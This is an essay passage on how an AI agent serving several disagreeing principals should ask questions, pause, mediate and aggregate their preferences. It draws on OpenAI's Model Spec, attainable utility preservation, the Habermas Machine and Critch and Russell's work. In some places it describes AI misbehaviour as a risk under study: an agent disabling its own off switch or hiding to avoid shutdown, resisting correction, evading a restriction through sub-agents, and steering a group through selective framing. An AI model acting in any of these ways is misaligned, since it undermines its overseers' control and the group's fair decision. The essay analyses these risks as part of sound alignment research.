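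Training an agent to ask more wouldn't be enough. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) scores the decision to ask by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that came on tasks with missing information. Recall is the share of those tasks on which the agent asked. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because if only 10 tasks in 100 have missing information, an agent that never asks still makes the right decision on 90.

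*CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for teaching agents to ask clarifying questions. Its agent asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed a lot in how often they judged correctly. These scores don't measure what an agent asked about, so an agent could score well by asking about the colour of the paving when the missing detail was about the roof.

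### Whom to ask and how to word the question

The agent should take questions of fact to whoever knows the answer, and questions of priority to whoever has the authority to decide. A surveyor can say whether the roof will last another winter, but not whether the co-operative should fix it before the courtyard.

On priorities, the group's voting rule determines whose answer could settle a disagreement. Suppose two of three officers can decide, and Ana and Ben disagree and won't change their minds. Only Chen can settle it, so *r* is roughly the chance of reaching Chen within the week. If Chen reads messages most evenings, *r* might be 0.8, and holding is worth the fee. If Chen is hiking without a signal, *r* might be 0.2, and the agent should guess.

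Even when only Chen's answer counts, the agent should send the question to all three. Ana or Ben might change their mind after seeing the supplier's terms. And if Ben later learned that the agent had privately asked Chen for the deciding vote, he would reasonably wonder how it had described his position.

If the group has no voting rule, the agent should ask Ana and Ben to agree on one before Chen replies, while neither knows whom the rule will favour.

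*Asking What Matters* (2026), on clarification in software projects, studies which missing information is most valuable and, separately, what makes a question answerable. Both matter here. "If the roof needs the same money, should I still sign?" is important, and any of the officers can answer it in a word. "What are your priorities for the buildings?" is also important but hard to answer usefully by Friday. "Do you want the slabs delivered in the morning?" is easy to answer but nearly irrelevant.

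These experiments involve one user per task, so they don't test whether a question favours one member over another. It easily could. "Ben has objected to the work we all agreed. Shall I carry on?" assumes there was an agreement and makes Ben the obstacle. "Are you sure you want to spend the roof money on paving?" does the same to Ana. A fairer message would be:

> The supplier needs a signature by Friday. Ana has asked me to sign, and Ben has asked me to stop and save the money for the roof. If I sign and you later decide to stop, it will cost about £10,000. If I cancel and you later decide to go on, it will cost about £8,000. For £2,000 I can keep both options open for a week. Which would you like me to do?

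This gives both requests in the officers' own terms and states what each mistake would cost. It still mentions signing first, so the agent could reverse the sequence in some copies. It also needs a sentence about what will happen if nobody replies. "If I don't hear from you, I'll sign" helps Ana, and "the order will lapse" helps Ben. Holding is the most even-handed default, but the agent should offer it only if the chance of an answer justifies the fee. The officers need to know the default in advance so they know what their silence will do.

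The agent also has to decide whether the officers should see each other's replies. In the three-overseer calculation, the majority did well because people made their mistakes independently, which is less likely if Chen reads Ana's argument first. But separate conversations would leave only the agent knowing everyone's position. It can avoid both problems by collecting the replies separately and then showing them all to everyone at once. If the officers turn out to want different things, they will need to talk to each other, and independent answers matter less.

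### What OpenAI's rules say about guessing

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec allows a lot of guessing. If a request is unclear, the assistant should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. It should be more cautious when acting in the world, and try to minimise irreversible harm from misunderstandings. When asked to clean up someone's inbox, for example, it offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

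The same text warns against asking too much, because a scope that requires confirmation for trivial steps could train users to confirm everything automatically, like the two inattentive overseers above. To avoid needless questions, the assistant should assume that a user has roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person. This assumption helps with the colour of the paving but not with whether to do the courtyard or the roof first, because a reasonable person could choose either order.

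OpenAI has a more specific rule for instructions that reach the assistant through a tool, as Ben's objection would if he sent it by email. The assistant can follow them if they are clearly intended and low-risk, but should seek clarification if they might be intended and could have serious side effects. "Stop digging" is probably low-risk, but the assistant should ask before acting on "Cancel the order."

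The October 2026 revision puts more weight on what people would want after reflection. According to Mowshowitz, the model should check with people when they might not stand by a request after thinking it over, or when a new opportunity has come up that they might want. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reconsider, but its prediction of regret doesn't count as the user's decision not to send the email. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself.

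The agent can therefore use *p* to decide whether to ask, what to ask about and how urgently, but it can't treat *p* as a vote. Even if the agent is 95% sure that Chen would side with Ben, Chen hasn't sided with anyone, and the agent shouldn't tell Ana that she has lost two to one.

This restraint can increase losses. With *p* at 0.95, signing has an expected loss of 0.5 and holding has a loss of 2, so an agent that always refused to act on estimates would lose an extra 1.5 on average each time. The rule doesn't seem to require that refusal. If the officers authorised the order, an agent that signs at 0.95 is carrying out their last decision and using its estimate only to judge whether that decision still stands.

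Cancelling is different because no decision by the group supports it, even though the arithmetic is almost symmetrical. With *p* at 0.05, its expected loss is only 0.4, but the agent would be relying on Ben's message and a guess about the other two officers. Letting the order lapse would have the same effect, so doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem. If the agent can't reach anyone and can't justify the fee, it may still have to choose the option with the smaller expected loss, but it should warn all three officers before the deadline.

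When an agent guesses, it should record that it guessed. It could write, "I signed because the order was about to lapse and I thought you would probably confirm it. You have not yet decided between the courtyard and the roof." This leaves the question open. If its notes say only "The group chose to go on", the agent will take that as fact in its next session, and the officers will again be treated as having agreed to something they didn't.

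## What to do while the principals decide

While the officers decide, the agent should keep their options open, and it can also help them choose. These two jobs can conflict. If the agent persuades Ben to change his mind, it removes one of the options almost as surely as if it had signed the order.

### Measuring what an action rules out

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) turns the vague advice to "keep the options open" into something an agent can calculate. It starts from the problem that designers often give an agent a slightly wrong goal and notice only after it has acted. They can correct the goal, but if a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. Nobody knows in advance what the right goal will be, but a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. The agent should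 therefore avoid actions that greatly change how well it could pursue other goals, an approach the paper calls attainable utility preservation (AUP).

The agent compares each possible action with doing nothing:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer supplies *n* other goals. *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal *i* over time if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. The agent then subtracts the penalty from the reward for its actual task, *R*:

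$$\text{Adjusted reward} = R(s,a) - \lambda \times \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

Scale is usually the sum of the *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅), which is the total the agent could still achieve on those goals after doing nothing. Dividing by it cancels the units. The designer chooses λ, and a higher value makes the agent more cautious.

The penalty also covers gains because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from hiding. Suppose someone would switch the agent off if it did nothing. Hiding would then leave it better able to pursue almost any goal than doing nothing would.

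Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds where an agent could do irreversible damage, such as pushing a crate into a corner. They generated the other goals at random, so the goals contained no information about crates. Five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid the damage, but with λ above 1 it never finished its task. The simplest version of the agent also disabled its own off switch, because the shutdown was two steps away and the formula covers only one step ahead. Simulating several steps is one remedy.

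*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limits of the original method. The agent has to compute how well it could do on every extra goal, the designer has no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and the method gives no guarantee about how often the agent will still do harm.

In the courtyard there is a more basic difficulty, which is what "doing nothing" means. Take two goals, finishing the courtyard and saving the money for the roof, and score each action at 10 minus its loss in the invented figures. On Friday, the unscaled penalties are:

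| Action | Courtyard goal | Roof goal | Penalty compared with doing nothing | Penalty compared with holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 10 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Cancel | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Hold for a week | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The standard formula penalises the agent for keeping both options open but not for cancelling. Counting only losses doesn't fix this, since holding would still have a penalty of 2 and cancelling would have none. The order lapses if the agent does nothing, so the formula treats Ben's preferred outcome as the default.

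Turner and colleagues considered two other baselines. The first is the starting state. An agent using it would treat the trench as damage and might try to fill it in. The second is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have been thrown away without it. A courtyard agent might similarly pay to hold the order and then let it lapse. None of these baselines suits a divided group very well. The last column of the table gives a more sensible ranking, but only because it assumes that holding is the neutral choice.

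### A deal that leaves nothing to trade

Alexander Turner later sketched an extension of AUP to several principals. For example, an agent might make drinks for two people, one who wants only coffee and one who wants only tea. It currently makes one of each per turn, but it could switch permanently to making two coffees or two teas.

If the two people negotiate a deal that can't be improved for one without hurting the other, then under standard assumptions the agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If coffee has weight θ, making both drinks is worth 1 per turn and making only coffee is worth 2θ. At a weight of 0.6, coffee alone is worth 1.2, so the agent never makes tea again. At any weight other than one half, it stops making one of the drinks.

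This may be acceptable if the two never deal with each other again. But the tea drinker might later find a diamond that is worthless to them and worth 1,000 to the coffee drinker. The tea drinker would happily trade it for control of the agent if the agent could still make tea. Because the agent carried out the original deal so thoroughly that it no longer can, the coffee drinker, who won the negotiation, misses out on the diamond.

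In principle the agent could foresee all this by modelling everything the two people might do, but that is a very hard calculation. Turner's suggestion is that it should act as if they will renegotiate. The formula Turner gives is for a closely related problem, in which an agent doesn't know whether coffee or tea is the right goal and has a chance *p* of finding out on each turn:

$$R(s) = \theta u_c(s) + (1-\theta)u_t(s) + \frac{p}{1-p}\Big[\theta V_c(s) + (1-\theta)V_t(s)\Big]$$

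*u<sub>c</sub>* and *u<sub>t</sub>* are what the coffee drinker and the tea drinker get now. *V<sub>c</sub>* and *V<sub>t</sub>* are the most the agent could give each from now on if it served that person alone. The agent discounts future turns by (1 − *p*)γ, where γ is the ordinary discount for each turn of delay. The bracket therefore rewards the agent for staying able to serve both people, which matters more when a change of instructions is likely.

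With invented values of 0.1 for *p* and 0.9 for γ, and a weight of 0.6 on coffee, making both drinks scores about 3.1 per turn and making only coffee scores 2.5, so the agent now keeps making both. It would still give up tea under a very lopsided deal, one that puts a weight above about 0.74 on coffee.

The officers could run into the same problem after a compromise. Suppose they agree to put the courtyard first and the roof second, and the agent sells the scaffolding reserved for the roof to raise money for paving. If the survey comes back worse than expected, the officers will want to reopen the deal, but the agent will already have made the roof work impossible.

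Turner called the extension a first attempt, made after less than 20 hours of thought, and admitted several gaps:

- Being unsure which goal is right may not be equivalent to serving a negotiated mixture of goals.
- Turner had not thought much about more than two principals, and the courtyard has three.
- Somebody still has to specify what each principal wants.
- An agent that is able to serve everyone may still refuse correction.
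- If there are several agents, one that can make tea won't necessarily let another make it.

Turner has also since abandoned the assumption, common in such work, that a reward function specifies a trained system's goals. The formula is therefore more useful for describing a good interim decision than for training an agent to make one.

### Choosing by the worst case

The officers may not trust the agent's estimate of what they will decide, and Ana could fairly ask where the 69% came from. Without that estimate, the agent can still work out the most each option could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight, and choose the option where that figure is smallest. Signing could lose £10,000, cancelling £8,000 and holding £2,000, so the agent should hold. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret.

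The worst-case rule ignores evidence, which is sometimes a serious fault. If all three officers had told the agent they would almost certainly go on, it would still pay to hold under this rule, whereas it would sign under the expected-loss calculation.

Like the expected-loss calculation, it depends on the officers deciding within the week. If they don't, and the agent then has to cancel, the total loss could be 10, as bad as signing now, and a second week of waiting would raise it to 12. So the agent should set a limit in advance on how long it will wait.

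If the supplier refuses to keep the slot, the worst-case rule favors cancelling, because the most it could lose is 8, compared with 10 for signing. The expected-loss calculation favors signing, which has an expected loss of 3.1, compared with 5.5 for cancelling. The two rules disagree whenever the chance of going on is above about 56%, so the agent's choice of method would settle the dispute between Ana and Ben. A small change in the supplier's terms could also reverse the worst-case answer. If cancelling could lose 11, the agent would sign under that rule, even though nothing about the officers had changed.

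Expected loss seems the better guide if the agent's estimate rests on real evidence, such as how these officers have settled similar arguments. The worst case deserves more weight when the agent has almost no evidence, or when one of the losses would ruin the co-operative. Either way, the agent should tell the officers which rule it intends to use, early enough for them to object.

Before it accepts that holding is impossible, the agent should look for other holding actions. It could ask for two more days, sign with a right to cancel, or find out whether another supplier has the same slabs. It could also order fewer slabs. If the losses shrink in proportion to the order, ordering four-ninths of the slabs loses about 4.4 whatever the group decides, which is much better than a possible 8 or 10. In practice the losses probably won't shrink that neatly, because a partly paved courtyard might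 be no use to anyone. The open trench needs a fence whatever the group decides, and putting one up doesn't depend on the supplier.

### Whether a pause favours one side

One objection to pausing is that it favours whoever likes things as they are. Someone who opposes all building work could be happy with an agent that stops whenever members disagree. Civil servants under a caretaker convention face the same complaint.

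It is partly right, but holding the order differs from leaving things alone, which would give Ben the outcome he wants. It's also unclear what counts as the status quo. Ben could point to the money still in the bank, and Ana to the trench and the plan that everyone supposedly approved. A better test of neutrality is how much worse the pause makes each member's preferred outcome. Here it makes the outcome worse by 2 whether the group goes on or stops.

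Those figures could easily be unequal. If a leak in the roof adds 3 to the repair bill each week, a week's hold costs 5 if the group settles on the roof and 2 if it settles on the courtyard. The agent might even this out by paying for a tarpaulin, if that is cheap. Sometimes no pause can be made neutral. If one member is trying to stop the agent from publishing her home address and another wants it published today, waiting gives the first member everything she wants for now. Waiting is still the right choice, because the agent can publish an address later but can't unpublish it. But the agent shouldn't pretend that waiting treats both members equally.

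A member could also abuse pauses to get their way. If every objection leads to a week's pause, Ben can object every Thursday until the supplier gives up. A sensible limit is one pause per dispute, with another only if a new fact emerges or the group asks for it. The agent should apply the same limit if Ana gains from the delay.

### What a safe pause contains

Simply halting can leave things worse than either finishing or never starting. An agent that stops halfway through moving the co-operative's records to a new system might leave tenants unable to report a leak. A safe pause has at least these parts:

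1. The agent secures half-finished work. It fences the trench, and it either completes the current step of the records move or returns to the last version that worked.
2. It stops its sub-agents, meaning other agents to which it has handed parts of the job, and checks that each has actually stopped. Otherwise one of them might pay the supplier's deposit an hour after the agent has promised to wait.
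3. It records what it has done, what is still pending, which deadlines are coming and how to reverse each step.
4. It tells every member the same thing at the same time, including what it has stopped, what it is still doing and what the pause costs.
5. It gives the pause an end date and a spending limit, and says what will happen if nobody decides by then.

OpenAI's 2025 rules already include much of this. Before the assistant takes an irreversible step, OpenAI asks it to prepare for a sudden stop, for instance by making a backup, trying a dry run, or documenting its actions and how to undo them. OpenAI prefers steps the assistant can reverse itself to ones the user would have to work to reverse. Sub-agents and outside parties must work within the same limits and respect any request to stop.

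The time limit that OpenAI requires for every task could backfire in the courtyard example. If it ran out on Thursday night, the agent would stop as required and the order would lapse on Friday. A time limit for a group's agent therefore needs to specify both when the agent stops and what happens to each pending commitment.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision moved the rule on side effects from root to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but cites an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A user still has to override a user-level rule explicitly. Ana's "please hurry up" wouldn't be enough, but "don't worry about whether we can undo it" might be. For a group, it would make sense to require the same authority for waiving the rule as for taking the irreversible step. If two officers must sign the order, one officer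 alone shouldn't be able to waive the rule for it.

One part of the old section stayed at root level. The model must treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or test. So an agent that suspects the quarrel is a test should still fence the trench. Mowshowitz also reports a new note that the model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. If an authorized officer has told the agent not to sign, it shouldn't ask a sub-agent to sign for it.

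### Early experiments in helping groups agree

Pausing gives the officers more time, but they still have to decide. The agent may be able to help, since it knows the supplier's terms and has heard from everyone who replied.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained to write statements that a divided group would endorse. The study recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model then drafted 16 statements, a second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each one, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

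Participants preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time. That was a fairly easy test, because nobody had written those opinions to win general agreement. More impressively, in 40.8% of the rounds where the group started out divided, the model wrote at least one statement that every member agreed with to some degree.

The researchers also had the model write some statements without one or two members' opinions, and didn't tell the group. On a seven-point scale, the omitted members' agreement with these statements was 0.47 points lower than the others', but they rated the statements' quality about the same. So if the agent drafts a compromise from Ana's and Ben's messages alone, Chen may well find it clear and reasonable and still not agree with it.

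Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this into a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like a mediator who meets each party separately:

1. Each member, usually one of five, privately writes an opinion.
2. The system drafts several group statements, and the members rank them.
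3. Each member privately criticises the winning statement.
4. The system writes revised statements, and the members rank those too.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. Members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, though, and their groups had no round of criticism. When the system revised its statement after criticism, members preferred the revised version about two times in three.

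People's views also moved closer together. The researchers measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so that an even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 100. After mediation, the score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score didn't change in a comparison group of 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But an exploratory analysis found similar movement where a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the mediation procedure may explain the change more than the AI does.

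Support for the majority's side grew in 29–32% of rounds, and support for the minority's side in 20–26%. The system doesn't seem to have caused this difference by ignoring minorities. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. By the researchers' measure, the first drafts gave their views a weight of 29%, and this rose to 36% after the round of criticism. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority weren't significantly more likely to move towards it.

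The team repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the UK population, over three weekly sessions and nine contentious questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit didn't move.

These are good studies, but the models are now several generations old. Unlike the officers, the participants were discussing national policy with strangers, and nothing happened as a result. Agreeing on a statement is also easier than agreeing on a decision. Ana, Ben and Chen might all endorse "We want a sound roof and a pleasant courtyard, and we must live within our budget", and the agent still wouldn't know whether to sign. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly. Such a statement would be useful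 to the officers, but the agent must not treat it as an instruction.

### What critics and later work add

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up with a well-written statement of it. This would be a serious gap for the officers, whose argument is partly about the condition of a roof. An agent with access to the survey should check their claims about the roof against it.

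Another criticism is that a mediator who meets everyone separately leaves out much of what makes discussion worthwhile. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation may lose non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. That loss probably matters more to three officers of a housing co-operative than to strangers in an online study, because the officers will have to work together again next month. If Ana and Ben are willing to talk, the agent may help most by finding a time when Chen can join the call.

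Surprisingly little newer evidence shows whether any of this works. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes plenty of speculation and demonstrations but relatively few empirical evaluations. Some recent work addresses a different problem. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) proposes aligning language models through negotiation among several AI agents, because existing methods are limited where stakeholders' values conflict. That might produce better mediators, but an agreement between models doesn't show that the people they represent would accept it. The courtyard agent needs evidence from a trial on real committees with money at stake and a deadline, which none of these studies provides.

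### When help becomes steering

An agent can steer a group without saying anything false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two compromises all three officers would prefer to carrying on the argument:

| Compromise | Gain to Ana | Gain to Ben | Gain to Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper paving now, roof in the autumn | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Roof now, courtyard next year | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The cheaper paving would mostly benefit Ana and the roof would mostly benefit Ben, but everyone may accept either one if it is the only compromise the agent proposes. The agent would then have decided who benefits more, even though the group agreed unanimously. It should therefore show the officers every workable compromise it has found, or at least one that favors each side. Tessler and colleagues reduced their system's influence by letting members rank several statements, although the system had already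 picked which drafts they would see.

The agent should still share relevant facts, even when they favor one side. If the survey shows that the roof will last another ten years, telling the officers will help Ana, but keeping quiet to seem even-handed would help Ben and leave all three worse informed. The agent should give everyone the survey and let them read it for themselves. It would be steering the decision if it sent only the reassuring page, or told Chen about the survey just before Chen voted and Ben just after.

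Private conversations are the hardest part. An officer may tell the agent something they wouldn't tell the others. Ben, for example, might say he is willing to go on if someone guarantees the roof money. Sharing that could make a deal possible, but sharing it without Ben's permission would weaken his position. The agent could instead ask Ben whether it may suggest the idea as one of several, without his name. If Ana asks for help persuading Ben, the agent can reasonably help her set out her case, provided it offers Ben the same help and tells both that it has done so. But it shouldn't use what Ben has told it in confidence to work out which argument will persuade him.

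Before sending a draft, the agent can check it for bias by having a fresh copy of itself write another from the same messages, with Ana's and Ben's positions exchanged. If both drafts call the courtyard "the agreed plan", the bias is towards the courtyard. If both describe Ben as "raising concerns", the bias is against Ben. This check takes only seconds, but it won't catch everything, because both copies have the same blind spots.

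The agent should also be willing to report that the officers still disagree. If it treats continued disagreement as a failure, it will have an incentive to push the most flexible officer hardest. Training can create that incentive unintentionally. With three officers, movement towards the majority means that one particular person gives way. If Ben gives way, the agent should be able to show him everything it told the others, and he should be able to see why he changed his mind.

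When the officers seem to agree, the agent should ask each of them to confirm the decision itself, for example "sign the order on Friday and put off the roof until spring". Their approval of a well-balanced draft written by the agent isn't enough. Bakker and colleagues warn that people could pass off such a statement as unanimous when it isn't, or use it to justify actions the group never approved. If the agent resumed work because the officers approved its draft, it would again be relying on a consensus it had only assumed.

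## Acting for people who go on disagreeing

Suppose mediation fails. Chen comes back, listens to both sides and abstains, and the supplier won't hold the slot for another week. The agent has to decide what to do about the order, knowing that either Ana or Ben will object. To go on acting for all three officers, it needs some idea of what serving a group means when its members want different things.

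The usual minimum requirement is that a plan be Pareto-optimal, meaning it can't be improved for one member without making things worse for another. This rules out waste, such as paying for a slot nobody will use, but not much else. Signing and cancelling are both Pareto-optimal, because every alternative to signing is worse for Ana and every alternative to cancelling is worse for Ben. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that even a machine that serves one person and ignores the other meets this requirement.

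### A fixed weight for each member

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's choices must follow a simple formula if they meet two conditions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present them roughly like this:

- Each member ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, and so does whoever judges for the group. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
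- If one prospect is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with fixed positive weights:

$$U_{\text{group}} = w_{\text{Ana}}U_{\text{Ana}} + w_{\text{Ben}}U_{\text{Ben}} + w_{\text{Chen}}U_{\text{Chen}}$$

Two imaginary coin tosses show where the adding comes from. Suppose Ana cares only about the courtyard and Ben only about the roof, and leave Chen out. On the first toss, heads gets the co-operative both projects and tails gets it neither. On the second, heads gets it the courtyard alone and tails the roof alone. Ana has a 50% chance of her courtyard either way and Ben has a 50% chance of his roof, so neither minds which coin the group tosses. By the second condition, the tosses are equally good for the group.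 If having neither project counts as 0, then:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{both}) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{courtyard}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{roof})$$

So the two projects together are worth the sum of their separate values. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same step in a full proof about sharing out fruit.

Someone who cares about equal treatment will deny that the two tosses are equally good, even though Ana and Ben are indifferent between them beforehand. The first toss always treats Ana and Ben alike, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics accept the second condition when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are uncertain.

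Even if the officers accept both conditions, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so Ana's could be 0.98. Choosing equal weights doesn't solve this, because utilities derived from choices between gambles have no natural unit. If Ana's utilities run from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 100, equal weights give Ben ten times the influence. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) attributes the general form of this objection to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that nobody can fix the weights independently of the utility functions they multiply.

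If the agent rescaled everyone's utilities so that each member's best outcome counted as 1 and the worst as 0, Ana's mild preference for nicer paving would count as much as Ben's fear of water coming through his ceiling. A better scale would reflect how much each outcome matters to each person, but somebody has to make those comparisons between people. Harsanyi thought that anyone impartial who met his conditions had to act as if they had made them. An agent that uses weights has in effect made them too, so it should be able to tell the officers what its comparisons are.

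Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi never showed that these utilities measure well-being (Greaves 2017, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*). The utilities could partly reflect people's caution about risk. This matters a great deal for proving that morality requires the greatest total happiness, but less for the courtyard agent, whose job is to carry out what the officers choose. It's still another reason not to treat the sum of the officers' utilities as a measure of how well off they are.

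### When members expect different things

The weighted sum also requires the members to assign the same probabilities to what might happen. If they don't, then fixed weights can leave everyone worse off by their own lights, as Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove. After each observation, a Pareto-optimal agent has to choose the action that maximises:

$$\sum_j w_j \times P_j(\text{observations}) \times E_j[U_j]$$

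Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is member *j*'s starting weight, *P<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that *j* gave beforehand to what the agent has now observed, given what the agent did, and *E<sub>j</sub>*[*U<sub>j</sub>*] is how good the action looks to *j*, given *j*'s own beliefs. So the agent gives more weight to the wishes of members who predicted better. If every member gave the same probabilities, the *P<sub>j</sub>* are equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

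Critch and Russell describe a robot that will divide a cake between its two owners, Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole one at 30 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They have to choose the robot's plan before anyone sees the cake.

| Plan | What Alice expects | What Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
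| Always share the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give all of it to whoever was right | 27 | 27 |
| Always give it to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Alice works out the second plan as 0.9 × 30, and so does Bob, so both prefer it to sharing.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out that plan. Once it has seen the cake, whatever the colour, it shares the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, gives her everything if the weight is higher, and gives Bob everything if it is lower. At the exact thresholds, the robot is indifferent between two divisions and could use the colour to choose, but Critch and Russell find that one of the owners still expects no more than 20.

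The plan works when the weights shift. Both owners start with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and sharing scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so she gets all of it. If each owner were only 60% sure, the weights would move to 0.6 and 0.4 and the robot would share. Both owners would want that, since the bet would then be worth only 18 to each, compared with 20 from sharing.

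The extra term is needed because a Pareto-optimal plan, chosen before the robot sees the colour, maximises a weighted sum of the two owners' expected utilities. Each owner's expected utility is an average over the colours, weighted by that owner's probabilities. In the red part of the plan, Alice's utility is therefore multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, and the robot has to keep those factors when it sees red.

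In an invented version of the courtyard dispute, Ana and Ben disagree about whether the roof will last the winter, and a surveyor will report on Thursday. Ana thinks the surveyor is 80% likely to pass the roof, while Ben thinks the surveyor is 70% likely to condemn it. Each values their own project at 10, the other's at 0, and a compromise of cheaper paving and some roof repairs at 6. To keep the sums short, we leave out Chen and assume that the report won't change what Ana and Ben want.

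| Surveyor's report | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roof will last | 0.73 | 0.27 | Goes on with the courtyard |
| The roof won't last | 0.22 | 0.78 | Stops and repairs the roof |

Ana expects 8 from this plan and Ben expects 7, so both prefer it to the compromise.

A survey normally matters because it shows which repairs are urgent. Here it also changes how much Ana's and Ben's wishes count, which is much harder to justify, because being right about the roof doesn't make Ben's preferences more important than Ana's. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell show that the weights behave exactly like an agent's beliefs about which principal's whole outlook, facts and values together, is correct. Critch admits that people often regard mixing facts and values in this way as a mistake.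 The change in weights is better understood as the agent settling a bet between Ana and Ben about the roof.

It would keep settling bets for as long as it worked. If three separate events happened, and Ben had given each a probability of 0.7 and Ana had given each 0.2, his weight would rise from 0.5 to about 0.98. A member who gave a probability of zero to something that then happened would permanently lose all influence. The officers might accept one bet about a roof without wanting control of the co-operative to depend on every delivery date and weather forecast.

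### What happens when someone loses the bet

If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing from a robot he half owns. He liked the plan only while he expected the cake to be green, and once he sees that it is red, he would do better to demand half. Critch and Russell recognise that their scheme depends on the principals being willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. They leave to later work the case where principals keep some control of the agent, as committees normally do.

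This creates a problem for corrigibility. If the robot accepts a correction from either owner alone, the loser will always cancel the bet, and both owners can foresee that. If it refuses Bob's correction, it holds him to an instruction he has withdrawn. Requiring both owners to approve any change would preserve the bet, because Alice would refuse. But they would have to agree to that rule at the start and understand what they could lose under it.

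Ana and Ben have made no such agreement. If an agent worked out the ideal bet for them and then gave Ben control because the surveyor had condemned the roof, it would be enforcing a contract it had invented. The agent could offer them the bet before Thursday, and they might well accept. Without their consent, it should treat the survey only as information about the roof.

The result also depends on common knowledge of the members' beliefs. Each has to know what the others think, have taken it into account, and still disagree. If Ana is confident only because she hasn't read an old survey that Ben has read, the agent should send it to her. If Ben has already spoken to this week's surveyor, the bet would reward him for keeping what he learned to himself. Critch suggests that members might trade some influence over the machine for information, but has no procedure for this yet.

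People could also lie about what they believe, which Critch lists as another unsolved problem. In the cake example, with equal starting weights, Bob could say he is 50% sure of green when he is really 90% sure. If the cake is green, the robot still gives him all of it. If it's red, Alice's weight rises only to 0.64, just short of two thirds, so the robot shares the cake. By his true beliefs, Bob now expects 29 instead of 27. Alice expects 18, less than she would have had from always sharing.

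### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A deeper objection is that the owners' agreement to bet may not be a good reason to let the robot do it. If their utilities are comparable, betting gives the two of them a total of 30 whatever colour the cake is, while sharing gives them 40. Alice and Bob both favour the bet only because they have opposite beliefs about the colour and opposite wishes about who should get the cake.

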